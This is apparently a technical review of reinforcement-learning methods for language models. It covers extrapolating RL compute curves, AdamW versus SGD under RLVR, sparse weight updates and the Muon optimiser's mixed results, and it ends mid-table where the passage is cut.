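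*EdgeBench* (2026) measures how much an AI agent improves its result on a task over two hours of work. On a set of 18 tasks, this "learning speed" rose about eightfold between GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and the fitted trend for the best models doubles about every three months. Later models also turned a larger share of their submissions into improvements, so the rise doesn't come only from trying more often. But the trend compares finished products, so it can't separate the effects of better pretraining, more RL and better RL. It also doesn't account for how much compute each model's training took.

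*Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) plots an efficiency score for open models against their release dates and finds a rising trend. The score is average accuracy divided by the logarithm of the compute used to answer, so it measures efficiency in using a model rather than training it. The logarithm also makes the score hard to interpret as a compute saving. A model that kept its accuracy while cutting its compute tenfold, from $10^{14}$ to $10^{13}$ FLOP, would raise its score by less than 8%.

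To measure a yearly rate of improvement, someone could take one base model and one set of problems, run each year's standard RL recipe, and record the compute each needs to reach a fixed pass rate, much as Patel and Han did for pretraining. Khatri and colleagues did part of this by running recipes based on those of DeepSeek, DAPO, Magistral (from the French company Mistral) and MiniMax on the same model and data, and ScaleRL had the highest ceiling. However, all the recipes date from 2025, which is too short a period to show a trend. The rate would also depend on the target pass rate, because the recipes have different ceilings. If only the newest recipe can reach the target, its gain over the older ones is undefined.

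### How far the curves can be trusted

Khatri and colleagues fitted the sigmoid to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run, and the fitted curve closely predicted the rest. This was not a very demanding test, because on that curve the run had already made 93% of its possible gain by the halfway point and would have made 98% by the end. The second half was therefore expected to add at most three percentage points to the pass rate, so a guess of no further improvement would also have been close.

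The predicted ceiling still depended on the choice of curve. A power law fitted to the same part of the run predicted a ceiling of 1.0, or 0.74 when the fit left out the first 5,000 GPU-hours. The sigmoid predicted 0.645 in both cases, and the run levelled off near 0.65.

A more serious limitation is that the validation problems come from the same dataset as the training problems and are nearly all mathematics. Khatri and colleagues found similar trends on AIME, a mathematics competition that was not part of the training data. But with small batches, scores on outside benchmarks stopped improving early while the validation score kept rising. A recipe's ceiling on the validation problems can therefore be a poor guide to how well the model will do on other problems.

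Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested the extrapolation on outside benchmarks. They trained a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters in two GRPO runs, one on 48,000 maths problems and one that added 5,000 coding problems. They fitted two laws to the first 200 steps and then continued both runs to step 350, which nearly doubled the GPU-hours. One law was the sigmoid. The other was log-linear, meaning that every doubling of compute adds the same number of points and there is no ceiling. (Other researchers have fitted the log-linear law to RL in chess.)

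Over the first 200 steps, the two laws were often nearly indistinguishable. That is what the mathematics predicts. If $q$ is the fraction of the possible gain already made, the slope of the sigmoid against the logarithm of compute is

$$\frac{dR}{d\ln C} = (A - R_0)\,B\,q\,(1 - q)$$

The slope stays within 16% of its maximum between 30% and 70% of the gain, so the curve is almost straight there. At 90% of the gain, the slope is 64% below its maximum. A run therefore has to get well past the midpoint of the gain before researchers can detect a ceiling in the data.

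Neither law was consistently more accurate over the extra 150 steps. The run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the log-linear law. The run with added code flattened out, and the sigmoid predicted it better on two mathematics benchmarks, on the planning benchmark ACPBench and on the average of all the benchmarks. Predictions were generally accurate for mathematics but less reliable for coding and planning.

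The fitted ceilings were less trustworthy than the curves. Cheng and colleagues repeated the fits with training steps in place of GPU-hours as the measure of compute. For the run with added code, the results were:

| Benchmark | Score at step 200 | Ceiling, fitted to GPU-hours | Ceiling, fitted to steps |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MATH500 | 88.3% | 90.4% | 90.9% |
| AIME 2024 | 46.2% | 46.6% | 45.8% |
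| AIME 2025 | 31.4% | 35.8% | 36.2% |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 36.7% | 48.5% | 38.0% |
| ACPBench (planning) | 72.1% | 76.2% | 74.0% |

On LiveCodeBench, the model had either 12 points or one point left to gain, depending on the unit. On AIME 2024, one of the fitted ceilings was below a score the model had already reached. For the math-only run, the fitted ceiling on MATH500 was 100% because the fitting procedure allowed nothing higher. Cheng and colleagues caution that such values don't establish where a long run would level off.

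Their runs stopped earlier on the curve than those of Khatri and colleagues, used a different recipe and were evaluated on harder tests, so the results don't contradict each other. Together they suggest that sigmoid fits can rank recipes on familiar problems once the runs are well past the curve's midpoint. A ceiling estimated from a shorter run could easily be wrong by more than the difference between two recipes' ceilings.

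The measure of performance also affects how far a curve can be extrapolated. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained agents from scratch on two games, Starpilot and Craftax. Average scores extrapolated poorly because the size of a game's rewards doesn't track how much an agent has learned. The researchers had every pair of agents play the same levels, counted the higher score on each level as a win, and computed Elo ratings, as in chess. The ratings rose linearly with the logarithm of compute, and extrapolating the line gave useful predictions at up to 100 times the compute.

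Even so, Zheng and colleagues argue against expecting scaling laws in every RL environment. In Craftax, the best model size fell over part of the range of budgets before rising again, which the smooth overall trend hid.

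## Adam and plain gradient descent in RL on language models

Mukherjee and colleagues found that AdamW and plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) performed equally well under RLVR, which is evidence against Adam's pretraining advantage carrying over directly to RL. The strength of that evidence depends on how large Adam's advantage is in pretraining on text and how well they ran the comparison.

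### What Adam adds to the gradient

Written out in full, Adam's update from the gradient $g$ at step $t$ is

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,g_t \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2$$

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta\,\frac{m_t/(1-\beta_1^t)}{\sqrt{v_t/(1-\beta_2^t)} + \varepsilon}$$

The running averages $m$ (of the gradient) and $v$ (of its square) start at zero, and dividing them by $1-\beta^t$, with each average's own $\beta$, corrects for this early in training. With the usual settings, $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.999$, $m$ covers roughly the last ten gradients and $v$ roughly the last thousand. AdamW adds weight decay to this rule.

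In the momentum average $m$, gradient components that keep changing sign largely cancel while persistent ones remain, which allows larger steps. *Towards Understanding Momentum Acceleration in River-Valley Loss Landscape* (2026) reports an experiment in which a 20-million-parameter model was trained on short stories using SGD with a high learning rate. Training diverged without momentum but reached a low loss with it.

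Dividing by $\sqrt{v}$ gives each parameter its own step size. If one parameter's gradient is steadily 0.001 and another's is 0.000001, SGD moves the first a thousand times as far as the second, while Adam moves both by about $\eta$. This helps in a transformer because the loss curves far more sharply along some parameters than along others, so a single learning rate that is safe for all of them is too small for most. Researchers have offered other explanations, such as occasional extreme gradients, and *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam–SGD Gap* (2026) argues against relying on any one of them.

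The gap between Adam and SGD is large. In *Revisiting the Adam-SGD Gap in LLM Pre-Training* (2026), a 124-million-parameter model trained from scratch reached a loss of 3.34 with Adam and 5.00 with SGD. These losses correspond to a typical probability for the right token of one in 28 with Adam and one in 148 with SGD. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) reports a loss 46% higher with SGD, even when SGD's learning rate was at least 100 times Adam's. Small batches narrow the gap, which is why AdamW saved less than half the compute in Gundlach and colleagues' ablation.

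### AdamW and SGD under RLVR

Mukherjee and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO on 35,000 maths problems. Each step used a fairly large batch of 256 problems with four rollouts each, and each run lasted about 270 steps. To see what each part of Adam contributes, they also ran RMSProp, which is roughly Adam without momentum, and SGD with momentum. The table gives each model's average score on six maths and science benchmarks, with answers limited to about 3,000 or 8,000 tokens.

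| Model | Answer limit | AdamW | SGD | SGD with momentum | RMSProp |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-8B | 3,000 | 55.6 | 55.8 | 47.1 | 57.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8,000 | 69.5 | 70.0 | 67.3 | 71.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 3,000 | 46.0 | 48.6 | 48.9 | 46.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 8,000 | 58.2 | 56.8 | 57.7 | 59.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3,000 | 29.2 | 29.4 | 27.4 | 29.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8,000 | 27.6 | 29.6 | 27.9 | 28.4 |

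SGD beat AdamW in five of the six rows, usually by very little. RMSProp beat AdamW in all six, so if either part of Adam was unhelpful here, it was more likely momentum than the per-parameter step sizes. But the six rows are not independent, because they come from two tests on each of three trained models.

On coding problems, Qwen3-1.7B's first-attempt success rate was 8.7 percentage points higher with SGD than with AdamW, averaged over four benchmarks. With ten attempts per problem, the lead shrank to 1.6 points. Mukherjee and colleagues also judge the optimisers comparable under PPO, although Qwen3-1.7B scored 37.4 on the AMC mathematics competition with SGD and 43.4 with AdamW.

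For a longer test, they ran Qwen3-1.7B for 500 steps on 260 kinds of synthetic task that become harder as the model improves. AdamW finished slightly ahead, 64.5 to 63.0 with answers of up to 16,000 tokens. It also led at 8,000 tokens, by 57.7 to 56.5. (The published average for AdamW is 57.1, but its six scores average 57.7.)

SGD's one undisputed advantage is that it stores neither $m$ nor $v$, which cut peak memory use by 15.7 GB on Qwen3-1.7B. A developer could use the freed memory for a larger model or batch, but saving memory doesn't reduce the number of rollouts.

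### How firm the tie is

Each year's AIME has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points on that test and more than half a point in the six-benchmark average. SGD's lead on Qwen3-8B at 8,000 tokens is therefore equivalent to about one AIME problem. On Qwen3-1.7B at the same length, AdamW's whole lead came from solving four more AIME problems over the two years tested, and SGD did better on the other four benchmarks.

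The worst result in the table, 47.1 for SGD with momentum, is also low entirely because of AIME, where the model solved 17 fewer problems than with plain SGD. It did slightly better on the other four benchmarks combined. Mukherjee and colleagues report one score per setting, with no error bars. Their results make a large advantage for AdamW unlikely, but AdamW could easily be a few points better or worse than SGD.

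Mukherjee and colleagues also tuned the optimizers unevenly. They tried five learning rates for SGD on Qwen3-8B, from 0.001 to 10, and chose 0.1. They reported the best of three rates for SGD with momentum and the best of two for RMSProp, but used $10^{-6}$ for every AdamW run. AdamW might have learned faster at a higher rate, because in the GRPO sweeps of *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026), training became unstable only above about $5 \times 10^{-6}$. Slow learning with AdamW might explain the coding result, in which the two models could solve nearly the same problems but the SGD model solved them more reliably.

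*The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026) uses a fairer design to compare AdamW with another optimiser, Muon. Its researchers tuned the learning rate separately for each starting model and each optimiser, then ran the best setting with three random seeds.

The benchmark tables also leave out the models' scores before RL, so they don't show how much RL added. If RL added little, almost any two optimisers would score about the same. The learning-rate sweep gives some reassurance that the choice of update did matter, because the reward with SGD was lower at a learning rate of 0.01 than at 0.1.

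The short length of the runs is a stronger objection. Some public RLVR models have trained for more than 3,000 steps, six times as long as the longest run here, and Khatri and colleagues found that the better of two recipes can be behind for much of a run. AdamW's small lead after 500 steps could be chance or the start of a gap.

### Two measurements inside the optimiser

Mukherjee and colleagues had a reason to expect the tie. They compared RLVR with supervised fine-tuning, in which a pretrained model learns to predict the tokens of chosen example answers. At step 50 of each, they recorded the gradients and Adam's averages for 430 million parameters of Qwen3-1.7B.

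They first measured how much $\sqrt{v}$ varies between parameters. If it were the same for every parameter, dividing by it would amount to using one learning rate for the whole network, as SGD does. The standard deviation was 22 times larger in supervised fine-tuning than in RLVR, so they inferred that per-parameter step sizes matter less in RLVR.

That inference is weak, because the standard deviation depends on the overall size of the gradients. If every gradient became 22 times smaller, the standard deviation of $\sqrt{v}$ would also fall 22-fold, yet Adam's steps would hardly change, since $m$ would shrink by the same factor. The relevant measure is the spread relative to the typical value, and Mukherjee and colleagues' own data show that this was still wide in RLVR. The effective learning rate, $\eta/(\sqrt{v}+\varepsilon)$, ranged from about 0.1 to 100 across parameters, with most between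 1 and 10. Adam was still scaling updates quite differently across parameters, even if the model's final score barely depended on it.

The other measurement was the cosine of the angle between the new gradient and the accumulated momentum. A cosine of 1 means they point the same way, and 0 means they are perpendicular. The cosine was 0.997 in supervised fine-tuning and −0.007 in RLVR. Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the difference to the changing data in RL, which would leave old gradients pointing in directions that no longer help.

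Noise could produce the same cosine similarity. Suppose every batch's gradient contains the same useful signal plus random noise 30 times as large. Two successive gradients then have a cosine similarity of about 0.001, even though the useful direction never changes. Averaging many gradients would help because the noise would cancel.

### Whether old gradients mislead

Experiments on game-playing agents had already cast doubt on the idea that old gradients are harmful. Ellis, Jackson and colleagues (2024), in *Adam on Local Time*, studied what happens to Adam when an agent's training objective changes abruptly, for instance when it gathers a new batch of experience. If gradients suddenly become much larger, $m$ adjusts within about ten steps while $v$ takes about a thousand, so Adam divides a large number by one that is still small. For a very large jump, their formula for the size of the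 $n$th step afterwards, in units of the normal step, reduces to

$$\frac{1-\beta_1^{\,n}}{\sqrt{1-\beta_2^{\,n}}}$$

With the usual settings, the first step after a change of objective is 3.2 times the normal size and the twelfth is 6.6 times. The proposed remedy is to reset the step counter $t$ to zero at each change but keep $m$ and $v$. The divisors in Adam's formula then shrink the oversized steps.

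On a set of Atari games, DQN agents trained this way reached 65.7% of human performance, compared with 28.8% for ordinary Adam. Agents that also discarded $m$ and $v$ reached only 23.5%, and with PPO the full reset did dramatically worse. Mukherjee and colleagues cite this work as support for the idea that stale momentum hurts RL, but Ellis and colleagues concluded that keeping the old averages was valuable and that the problem was the size of the steps. (The real jumps were also modest. Gradients grew by about 29% at each change for PPO with Adam in Craftax.)

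Wang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Momentum Help in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards?*, tested momentum in RLVR. They began with a simplified model of one prompt and a fixed list of possible answers. With the momentum coefficient $\beta$ fixed, the average benefit of momentum shrinks in proportion to the learning rate, while random variation between runs shrinks only with the square root of the learning rate. Cutting the learning rate 100-fold therefore cuts the benefit 100-fold but the variation only tenfold, which leaves the benefit too small to distinguish from the variation. Keeping the benefit requires moving $\beta$ closer to 1 as the learning rate falls.

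They then trained Qwen2.5-32B with AdamW, using three random seeds per setting. After 150 steps, average accuracy was 44.2% without momentum and 44.3% with the usual $\beta_1 = 0.9$. This supports Mukherjee and colleagues' finding about momentum at its usual setting, on a model four times as large as their largest. But accuracy rose to 46.1% with $\beta_1 = 1 - 10^{-9}$, which makes Adam weight every gradient since the start of training almost equally. If old gradients pointed the wrong way, including all of them should have made the model worse. Noise therefore seems a better explanation for the near-zero cosine, and momentum may be useful in RLVR at settings that developers seldom try.

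### Why so few weights change

Mukherjee and colleagues also counted how many parameters RL changed by more than 0.00001. On the maths problems, AdamW changed about 9% of Qwen3-8B's parameters, and SGD changed about 0.01%, or about 800,000. On Qwen3-1.7B, SGD changed 0.06%, and 0.16% in the 500-step run. The changed parameters were spread across all the layers. Momentum didn't affect the count, whereas RMSProp changed more parameters than AdamW, so the difference between AdamW and SGD comes from the per-parameter step sizes.

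Small gradients explain much of it. The effective learning rates above imply that most gradients were between $10^{-7}$ and $10^{-6}$ in size. At a learning rate of 0.1, SGD moves a parameter with a gradient that small by $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ per step. Even if all 270 steps went in the same direction, the total would be between 0.000003 and 0.00003, so many parameters could never cross the threshold. Adam's steps are much larger because it rescales small gradients.

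Rounding also hides small weight changes. These models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which values near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart. Training programs usually keep a 32-bit copy of the weights in which tiny steps add up, but the 16-bit weight changes only when the total is large enough to reach the next value. A program that updates the 16-bit weights directly loses the small steps, and *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) finds that it then needs a higher learning rate to compensate.

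Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, object to fixed thresholds because the gap between neighbouring bfloat16 values grows with the size of the weight. They counted every weight whose stored value had changed. In the public models they examined, RLVR left 36% to 92% of the weights unchanged, compared with 0.6% to 19% for supervised fine-tuning. RLVR therefore changes fewer weights than supervised fine-tuning, but usually not as few as Mukherjee and colleagues' method indicates. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the apparent sparsity vanished.

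They think the location of the changes matters more than the number. Five RLVR runs from one base model, on different data and with different algorithms, tended to change the same weights. The changes mostly avoided the principal weights, which are the largest entries in a low-rank approximation of each weight matrix. When they rotated some layers of a model without changing its outputs, the overlap between runs fell to chance in those layers, so the pattern seems to come from the pretrained network.

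Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, show that a small share of the weights can also be enough. For each parameter $i$, they computed the Fisher information $F_i$, which measures how strongly the probabilities of the model's own answers respond to a change in that parameter. The expected gradient in RL satisfies

$$|g_i| \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_x[\mathrm{Var}(R \mid x)]}\;\sqrt{F_i}$$

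A reward of 0 or 1 has a variance of at most 0.25, so the gradient for parameter $i$ can't exceed half of $\sqrt{F_i}$. Training only the 0.1% of Qwen3-1.7B-Base's parameters that had the highest $F_i$ before RL, with the rest frozen, recovered 85% of the improvement from training all of them. Training the top 5% recovered 99%. This makes it less surprising that SGD could do well while changing so few parameters, though the ones it changes need not be those with the highest $F_i$.

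### RL or fine-tuning in general

Zhu and colleagues give a second example of a training technique that doesn't carry over. LoRA freezes the model and trains small added matrices. PiSSA, a variant designed for supervised fine-tuning, aims those matrices at the principal directions of the weights. In RLVR, PiSSA was no better than ordinary LoRA, and its training often collapsed at higher learning rates. That fits their finding that RLVR avoids the principal weights.

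For Adam, it is less clear that RL explains the difference. The evidence for a large gap between Adam and SGD on text comes from models trained from scratch, whereas Mukherjee and colleagues started from pretrained models. They did not run SGD in supervised fine-tuning, which would have separated the effect of RL from the effect of starting with a pretrained model.

*Full Fine-Tuning is not the Problem* (2026) suggests that the starting point could matter. Its experiments fine-tuned CLIP, a pretrained model that matches images with text, on 1 to 16 labelled examples per class. SGD raised accuracy by about 13 points on average, while Adam lowered it by about 44. But all the optimisers shared one simple training configuration, and a 44-point fall seems more likely to come from a badly chosen learning rate than from Adam itself.

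The evidence so far shows only that Adam's large advantage over plain gradient descent in next-token training mostly disappeared in fairly short RLVR runs on models of up to 8 billion parameters.

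## Muon in pretraining and in RL

Muon, an optimiser introduced by Jordan and colleagues in 2024, has begun to replace AdamW in some large pretraining runs, so it offers a second test of whether pretraining gains transfer directly to RL. Ruan, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Does Muon Help Agentic Reinforcement Learning?* that Muon's inventors left open whether it would also help in RL. Researchers who have since tried it there report results ranging from large gains to complete collapse.

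### How Muon turns a gradient into an update

AdamW sets a step size for each parameter, while Muon updates each weight matrix as a whole. A layer multiplies its input vector by the weight matrix, so an update to the matrix changes the layer's output, usually much more for some inputs than for others. The update's singular values measure these differences, each giving the factor by which the update stretches inputs along a particular direction.

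Muon first accumulates gradients in a momentum matrix, $M_t = \mu M_{t-1} + G_t$, where $G_t$ is the new gradient and $\mu$ is typically 0.95. This matrix can be decomposed as $M_t = U\Sigma V^\top$, where $\Sigma$ holds the singular values and $U$ and $V$ hold the directions. Muon then sets all the singular values to approximately 1, a step called orthogonalisation, which leaves approximately $UV^\top$.

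Suppose the momentum matrix is

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 4 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The matrix turns the vector (1, 1) into (9, 9) and leaves (1, −1) unchanged, so its singular values are 9 and 1. Plain gradient descent with momentum would change the layer's response to the first input nine times as much as its response to the second. Setting both singular values to 1 turns the matrix into the identity, so the two responses change equally.

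Computing the decomposition exactly takes too long for large matrices. Muon approximates the result with Newton–Schulz iterations, which need only matrix multiplication. It divides $M$ by the square root of the sum of its squared entries, here $\sqrt{82}$ or about 9.06, and calls the result $X$. It then repeats the following step, usually five times:

$$X \leftarrow 3.4445\,X - 4.7750\,XX^\top X + 2.0315\,X(X^\top X)^2$$

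Each step preserves the directions and turns a singular value $\sigma$ into $3.4445\sigma - 4.7750\sigma^3 + 2.0315\sigma^5$, as Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *Rethinking Muon Beyond Pretraining*. In the example, the two singular values develop as follows:

| Iterations | Stronger direction | Weaker direction |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.994 | 0.110 |
| 1 | 0.706 | 0.374 |
| 2 | 1.108 | 1.053 |
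| 3 | 0.714 | 0.682 |
| 4 | 1.098 | 1.134 |
| 5 | 0.703 | 0.753 |

The values hover around 1 without settling there, but a ninefold difference has shrunk to 7%.

Finally, Muon rescales the matrix and multiplies it by the learning rate $\eta$. There are two conventions for the rescaling. The original one multiplies by $\sqrt{\max(1, d_{\text{out}}/d_{\text{in}})}$, where $d_{\text{in}}$ and $d_{\text{out}}$ are the numbers of inputs and outputs. The root-mean-square (RMS) change to a weight is then about $\eta/\sqrt{d_{\text{in}}}$. The other convention, from Liu and colleagues (2025), multiplies by $0.2\sqrt{\max(d_{\text{out}}, d_{\text{in}})}$, which makes the RMS change about $0.2\eta$ in every matrix and roughly matches AdamW's. For a square matrix with 896 inputs and a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, the second convention produces changes six times as large as the first. Readers therefore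 need to know the convention to tell how large a change a given Muon learning rate produces.

Muon applies only to the matrices inside the network. AdamW usually still updates the embeddings, the output layer and parameters that are not matrices.

### How much faster pretraining becomes

Liu and colleagues used Muon to match AdamW's final loss with about 52% of the compute in models at the billion-parameter scale, according to Ruan and colleagues. That is a compute-equivalent gain of 1.9, or about three years of progress at the 1.24-fold yearly rate that Patel and Han measured for model recipes. Kimi K2, a Chinese language model with a trillion parameters, was later pretrained with a Muon variant called MuonClip.

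In a more careful comparison, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) found much smaller gains. They tested eleven optimisers on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters, using one to eight times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of text. On the smaller models, they varied one setting at a time for each optimiser until no single change helped. They then extrapolated the best settings to the largest model.

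Many papers on new optimisers took their AdamW baseline from the GPT-3 recipe. Wen and colleagues doubled the speed of that baseline on a 100-million-parameter model by changing only the learning rate. A new optimiser could therefore appear twice as fast as AdamW when it was only as fast as AdamW with a well-tuned learning rate.

No optimiser gave more than about a 1.4-fold speedup over the tuned baseline, measured by the tokens needed to reach a given loss. Muon's speedup was around 1.3 on small models and fell to 1.1 at 1.2 billion parameters. At that size, after 193 billion tokens, the Muon model averaged 66.98% on ten benchmarks and the AdamW model 67.15%. Wen and colleagues fitted scaling laws to 16 runs and predicted that at 7 billion parameters Muon would end with a slightly higher loss than AdamW. Muon also needs extra computation for each token, which a good implementation keeps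 below 10%, but that could still cancel most of a 1.1-fold speedup.

Wen and colleagues note that Liu and colleagues tested only the amount of text the Chinchilla law recommends and used the same settings, such as the learning rate, for both optimisers. Wen and colleagues' own prediction for 7 billion parameters has a different weakness, since it extrapolates from models less than a fifth that size. Developers chose Muon for a trillion-parameter run, which suggests that they expected it to help at scale, though they could have been wrong. The pretraining gain is therefore plausibly between 1.1 and 1.9, and an RL experiment with a few runs per setting would probably fail to detect a gain near the bottom of that range.

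Muon's advantage also seems to depend on batch size. Semenov and colleagues (2025) found that two relatives of AdamW that reduce gradient noise did better than Muon. Wen and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement with their own results to batch size. Semenov and colleagues did their most thorough tuning with batches of 20,000 to 100,000 tokens, while Wen and colleagues used at least 400,000. Smaller batches give noisier gradients. If noise reduces Muon's advantage even in pretraining, it could do more harm in RL.

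### Gains on household tasks

Ruan and colleagues tested Muon on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation in which an agent has up to 50 steps to complete a household task and receives its main reward only at the end. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, using three RL objectives: GRPO, GiGPO and GraphGPO. GiGPO builds on GRPO and also compares actions that different rollouts took from the same state. GraphGPO combines the rollouts into a map of states and gives credit to moves that bring the agent closer to the goal.

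Every run lasted 200 updates. Late success is the average success rate over the last 25 updates, and the area under the curve is the average over the whole run, so faster learning raises it. AdamW's standard learning rate was $10^{-6}$. Muon ran at $10^{-5}$, which is equivalent by a rule of thumb, and at $3 \times 10^{-5}$.

With the smallest model and GiGPO, Muon at the higher rate raised late success from 0.290 to 0.546. Ruan and colleagues also ran five seeds for each of the three objectives at this size. The average gains were 0.11 for GRPO, 0.24 for GiGPO and 0.11 for GraphGPO. The reported p-value of 0.001 implies that Muon won 14 of the 15 paired runs. The gains were less consistent at the lower rate.

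Larger models had less room to improve their final score, and most of the difference was in how fast they learned. The table compares them with Muon at the higher rate.

| Model and objective | AdamW rate | Late success, AdamW | Late success, Muon | Area, AdamW | Area, Muon |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.5B, GRPO | $10^{-6}$ | 0.598 | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.574 |
| 1.5B, GiGPO | $10^{-6}$ | 0.926 | 0.910 | 0.635 | 0.708 |
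| 1.5B, GraphGPO | $10^{-6}$ | 0.893 | 0.948 | 0.675 | 0.805 |
| 3B, GraphGPO | $10^{-6}$ | 0.945 | 0.936 | 0.792 | 0.856 |
| 3B, GraphGPO | $3 \times 10^{-6}$ | 0.940 | 0.936 | 0.853 | 0.856 |

The last two rows use the same Muon run. Tripling AdamW's learning rate removed nearly all of Muon's lead, much as better tuning did in pretraining. The 1.5-billion-parameter comparisons don't adjust AdamW's learning rate this way, so some of Muon's gains there might also shrink.

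Muon was still slightly faster early in training. It first reached a success rate of 0.75 after 30 updates, tuned AdamW after 40 and standard AdamW after 65. Each update used 128 rollouts, so Muon needed 3,840 rollouts and tuned AdamW 5,120, a 1.3-fold gain in sample efficiency. This figure is rough because it comes from one run of each optimizer and Ruan and colleagues evaluated the models only every five updates.

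The largest gain came on WebShop, a simulated online shop, where the share of tasks completed exactly late in training was 68.9% with Muon and 0.8% with AdamW. But AdamW ran only at its standard learning rate and hardly learned anything, so better tuning might have closed much of the gap.

### Bigger steps or better directions

At the higher learning rate, Muon's updates to the hidden matrices were 3.53 times as large as AdamW's in RMS terms, so its gains could come from the larger updates, the equalised directions or both. To separate these effects, Ruan and colleagues ran Muon with the convention that matches AdamW's update size, using the smallest model and GiGPO.

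| Optimiser | Update size relative to AdamW | Late success | Area under the curve |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AdamW | 1.00 | 0.384 | 0.153 |
| Muon, original convention | 3.53 | 0.656 | 0.192 |
| Muon, matched convention | 0.80 | 0.255 | 0.096 |

With steps of similar size, Muon finished below AdamW. It should have kept some of its lead if equalised directions made each step more useful.

The control is flawed because its supposedly matched steps were a fifth smaller than AdamW's and the change of convention also redistributed the updates across layers. The original convention gives matrices with 896 inputs changes 2.3 times as large as it gives matrices with 4,864 inputs, while the matched convention makes the changes equal in size. Results at this scale also vary a lot between runs, so the gap between 0.255 and 0.384 means little, though chance is less likely to explain why the whole gain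 disappeared.

AdamW did not get the same benefit from larger steps. At three times its standard learning rate, its late success under GiGPO ranged from 0.026 to 0.628 and averaged 0.282, compared with 0.345 at the standard rate. The mean fell to 0.073 at five times the standard rate and to zero at ten times.

Muon may tolerate larger updates because it spreads them more evenly over the available directions. Ruan and colleagues measured this evenness on a scale where 1 is perfectly even. In a GRPO run with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, AdamW's updates scored 0.015 and Muon's about 0.6. For updates of the same RMS size, the score is inversely proportional to the square of the largest singular value, so AdamW's largest singular value would be about $\sqrt{0.6/0.015}$, or 6.3, times Muon's. Muon could then make updates 3.5 times as large overall and still change the most affected direction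 less than AdamW does. This calculation is rough because the two measurements come from different runs.

On this reading, equalising directions helps because it makes large steps safe. A developer would still benefit if larger steps let the model learn from fewer rollouts. But the size of the benefit would depend on how much clipping and other limits on each update already restrict AdamW, and the pretraining speedup would not predict it well.

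The same group made a stronger claim in the title of a later paper, *Long-Horizon RL Needs Muon* (Ruan, Lin and colleagues, 2026). They trained two models with 2 and 4 billion parameters to fix bugs in software repositories. Their full recipe had a higher success rate during training than simpler recipes with either Adam or Muon, and several Adam runs deteriorated. The full recipe used Muon but also changed the baseline, the clipping and the penalties for long answers and tool errors, so those changes must explain its lead over the simpler Muon recipe. The curves also show selected runs, usually the longest available for each setting, so they are weak evidence that Muon is necessary.

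### Collapse on mathematics problems

Muon has done far worse on single-answer mathematics problems. Fan and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B on two sets of these problems with two RL algorithms, GRPO and GMPO. In all eight combinations of model, problem set and algorithm, accuracy with Muon stayed near zero, often below its level before training, while accuracy with AdamW improved.

They attribute the problem to noisy gradients. For each weight matrix, they divided the squared size of the average gradient by the average squared deviation from it. This signal-to-noise ratio was much lower under GRPO than in supervised fine-tuning. They argue that the useful signal lies in the few directions with large singular values, and that the other directions are mostly noise, which Muon amplifies to the same strength as the signal.

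Suppose a momentum matrix has 1,000 directions. Ten carry signal and have a singular value of 9, and the other 990 carry noise and have a singular value of 1. The signal directions account for 45% of the matrix's squared Frobenius norm before orthogonalisation and 1% after it.

Their remedy, Pion, changes the coefficients of the Newton–Schulz iterations so that large singular values go to 1 and small ones to 0. It first applies $1.875\sigma - 1.25\sigma^3 + 0.375\sigma^5$ to raise the values, then $2.5\sigma^3 - 1.5\sigma^5$ to suppress those that are still small. In the 2×2 example, two steps with the first polynomial and three with the second leave the stronger direction at 1.00 and reduce the weaker one to less than a millionth.

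Pion learned faster than AdamW in all eight settings. A version with the filter reversed, which strengthened weak directions and weakened strong ones, made no progress. Both results fit the noise explanation, but filtering alone was not enough to beat AdamW. Pion also had to process each attention head's part of the matrix separately, so that heads with different weight sizes could receive different updates. Muon still collapsed with the same per-head processing.

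Ruan and colleagues also cite blog posts in which Wei (2026) reports similar instability. Wei's alternative, Hopper, combines variance normalisation with a single Newton–Schulz step. In the example, one step leaves the stronger direction 1.9 times as strong as the weaker one, down from nine times.

Chen, Zhao and Wen (2026), in *Spectral-Driven Adaptive-Rank Optimizer for Large Language Model Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, provide some independent support for the idea that the signal occupies few directions. During GRPO, a growing share of the gradient's squared norm lay in its leading directions. They saw no such rise in supervised fine-tuning, and most of the rise in GRPO disappeared when they replaced the rewards with random ones.

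Their optimiser comparison looks like a second confirmation of the collapse, but it is less convincing. They searched learning rates from $10^{-6}$ to $2 \times 10^{-5}$ and reported average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks after 300 steps:

| Starting model | AdamW | Muon | SGD |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 22.2 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
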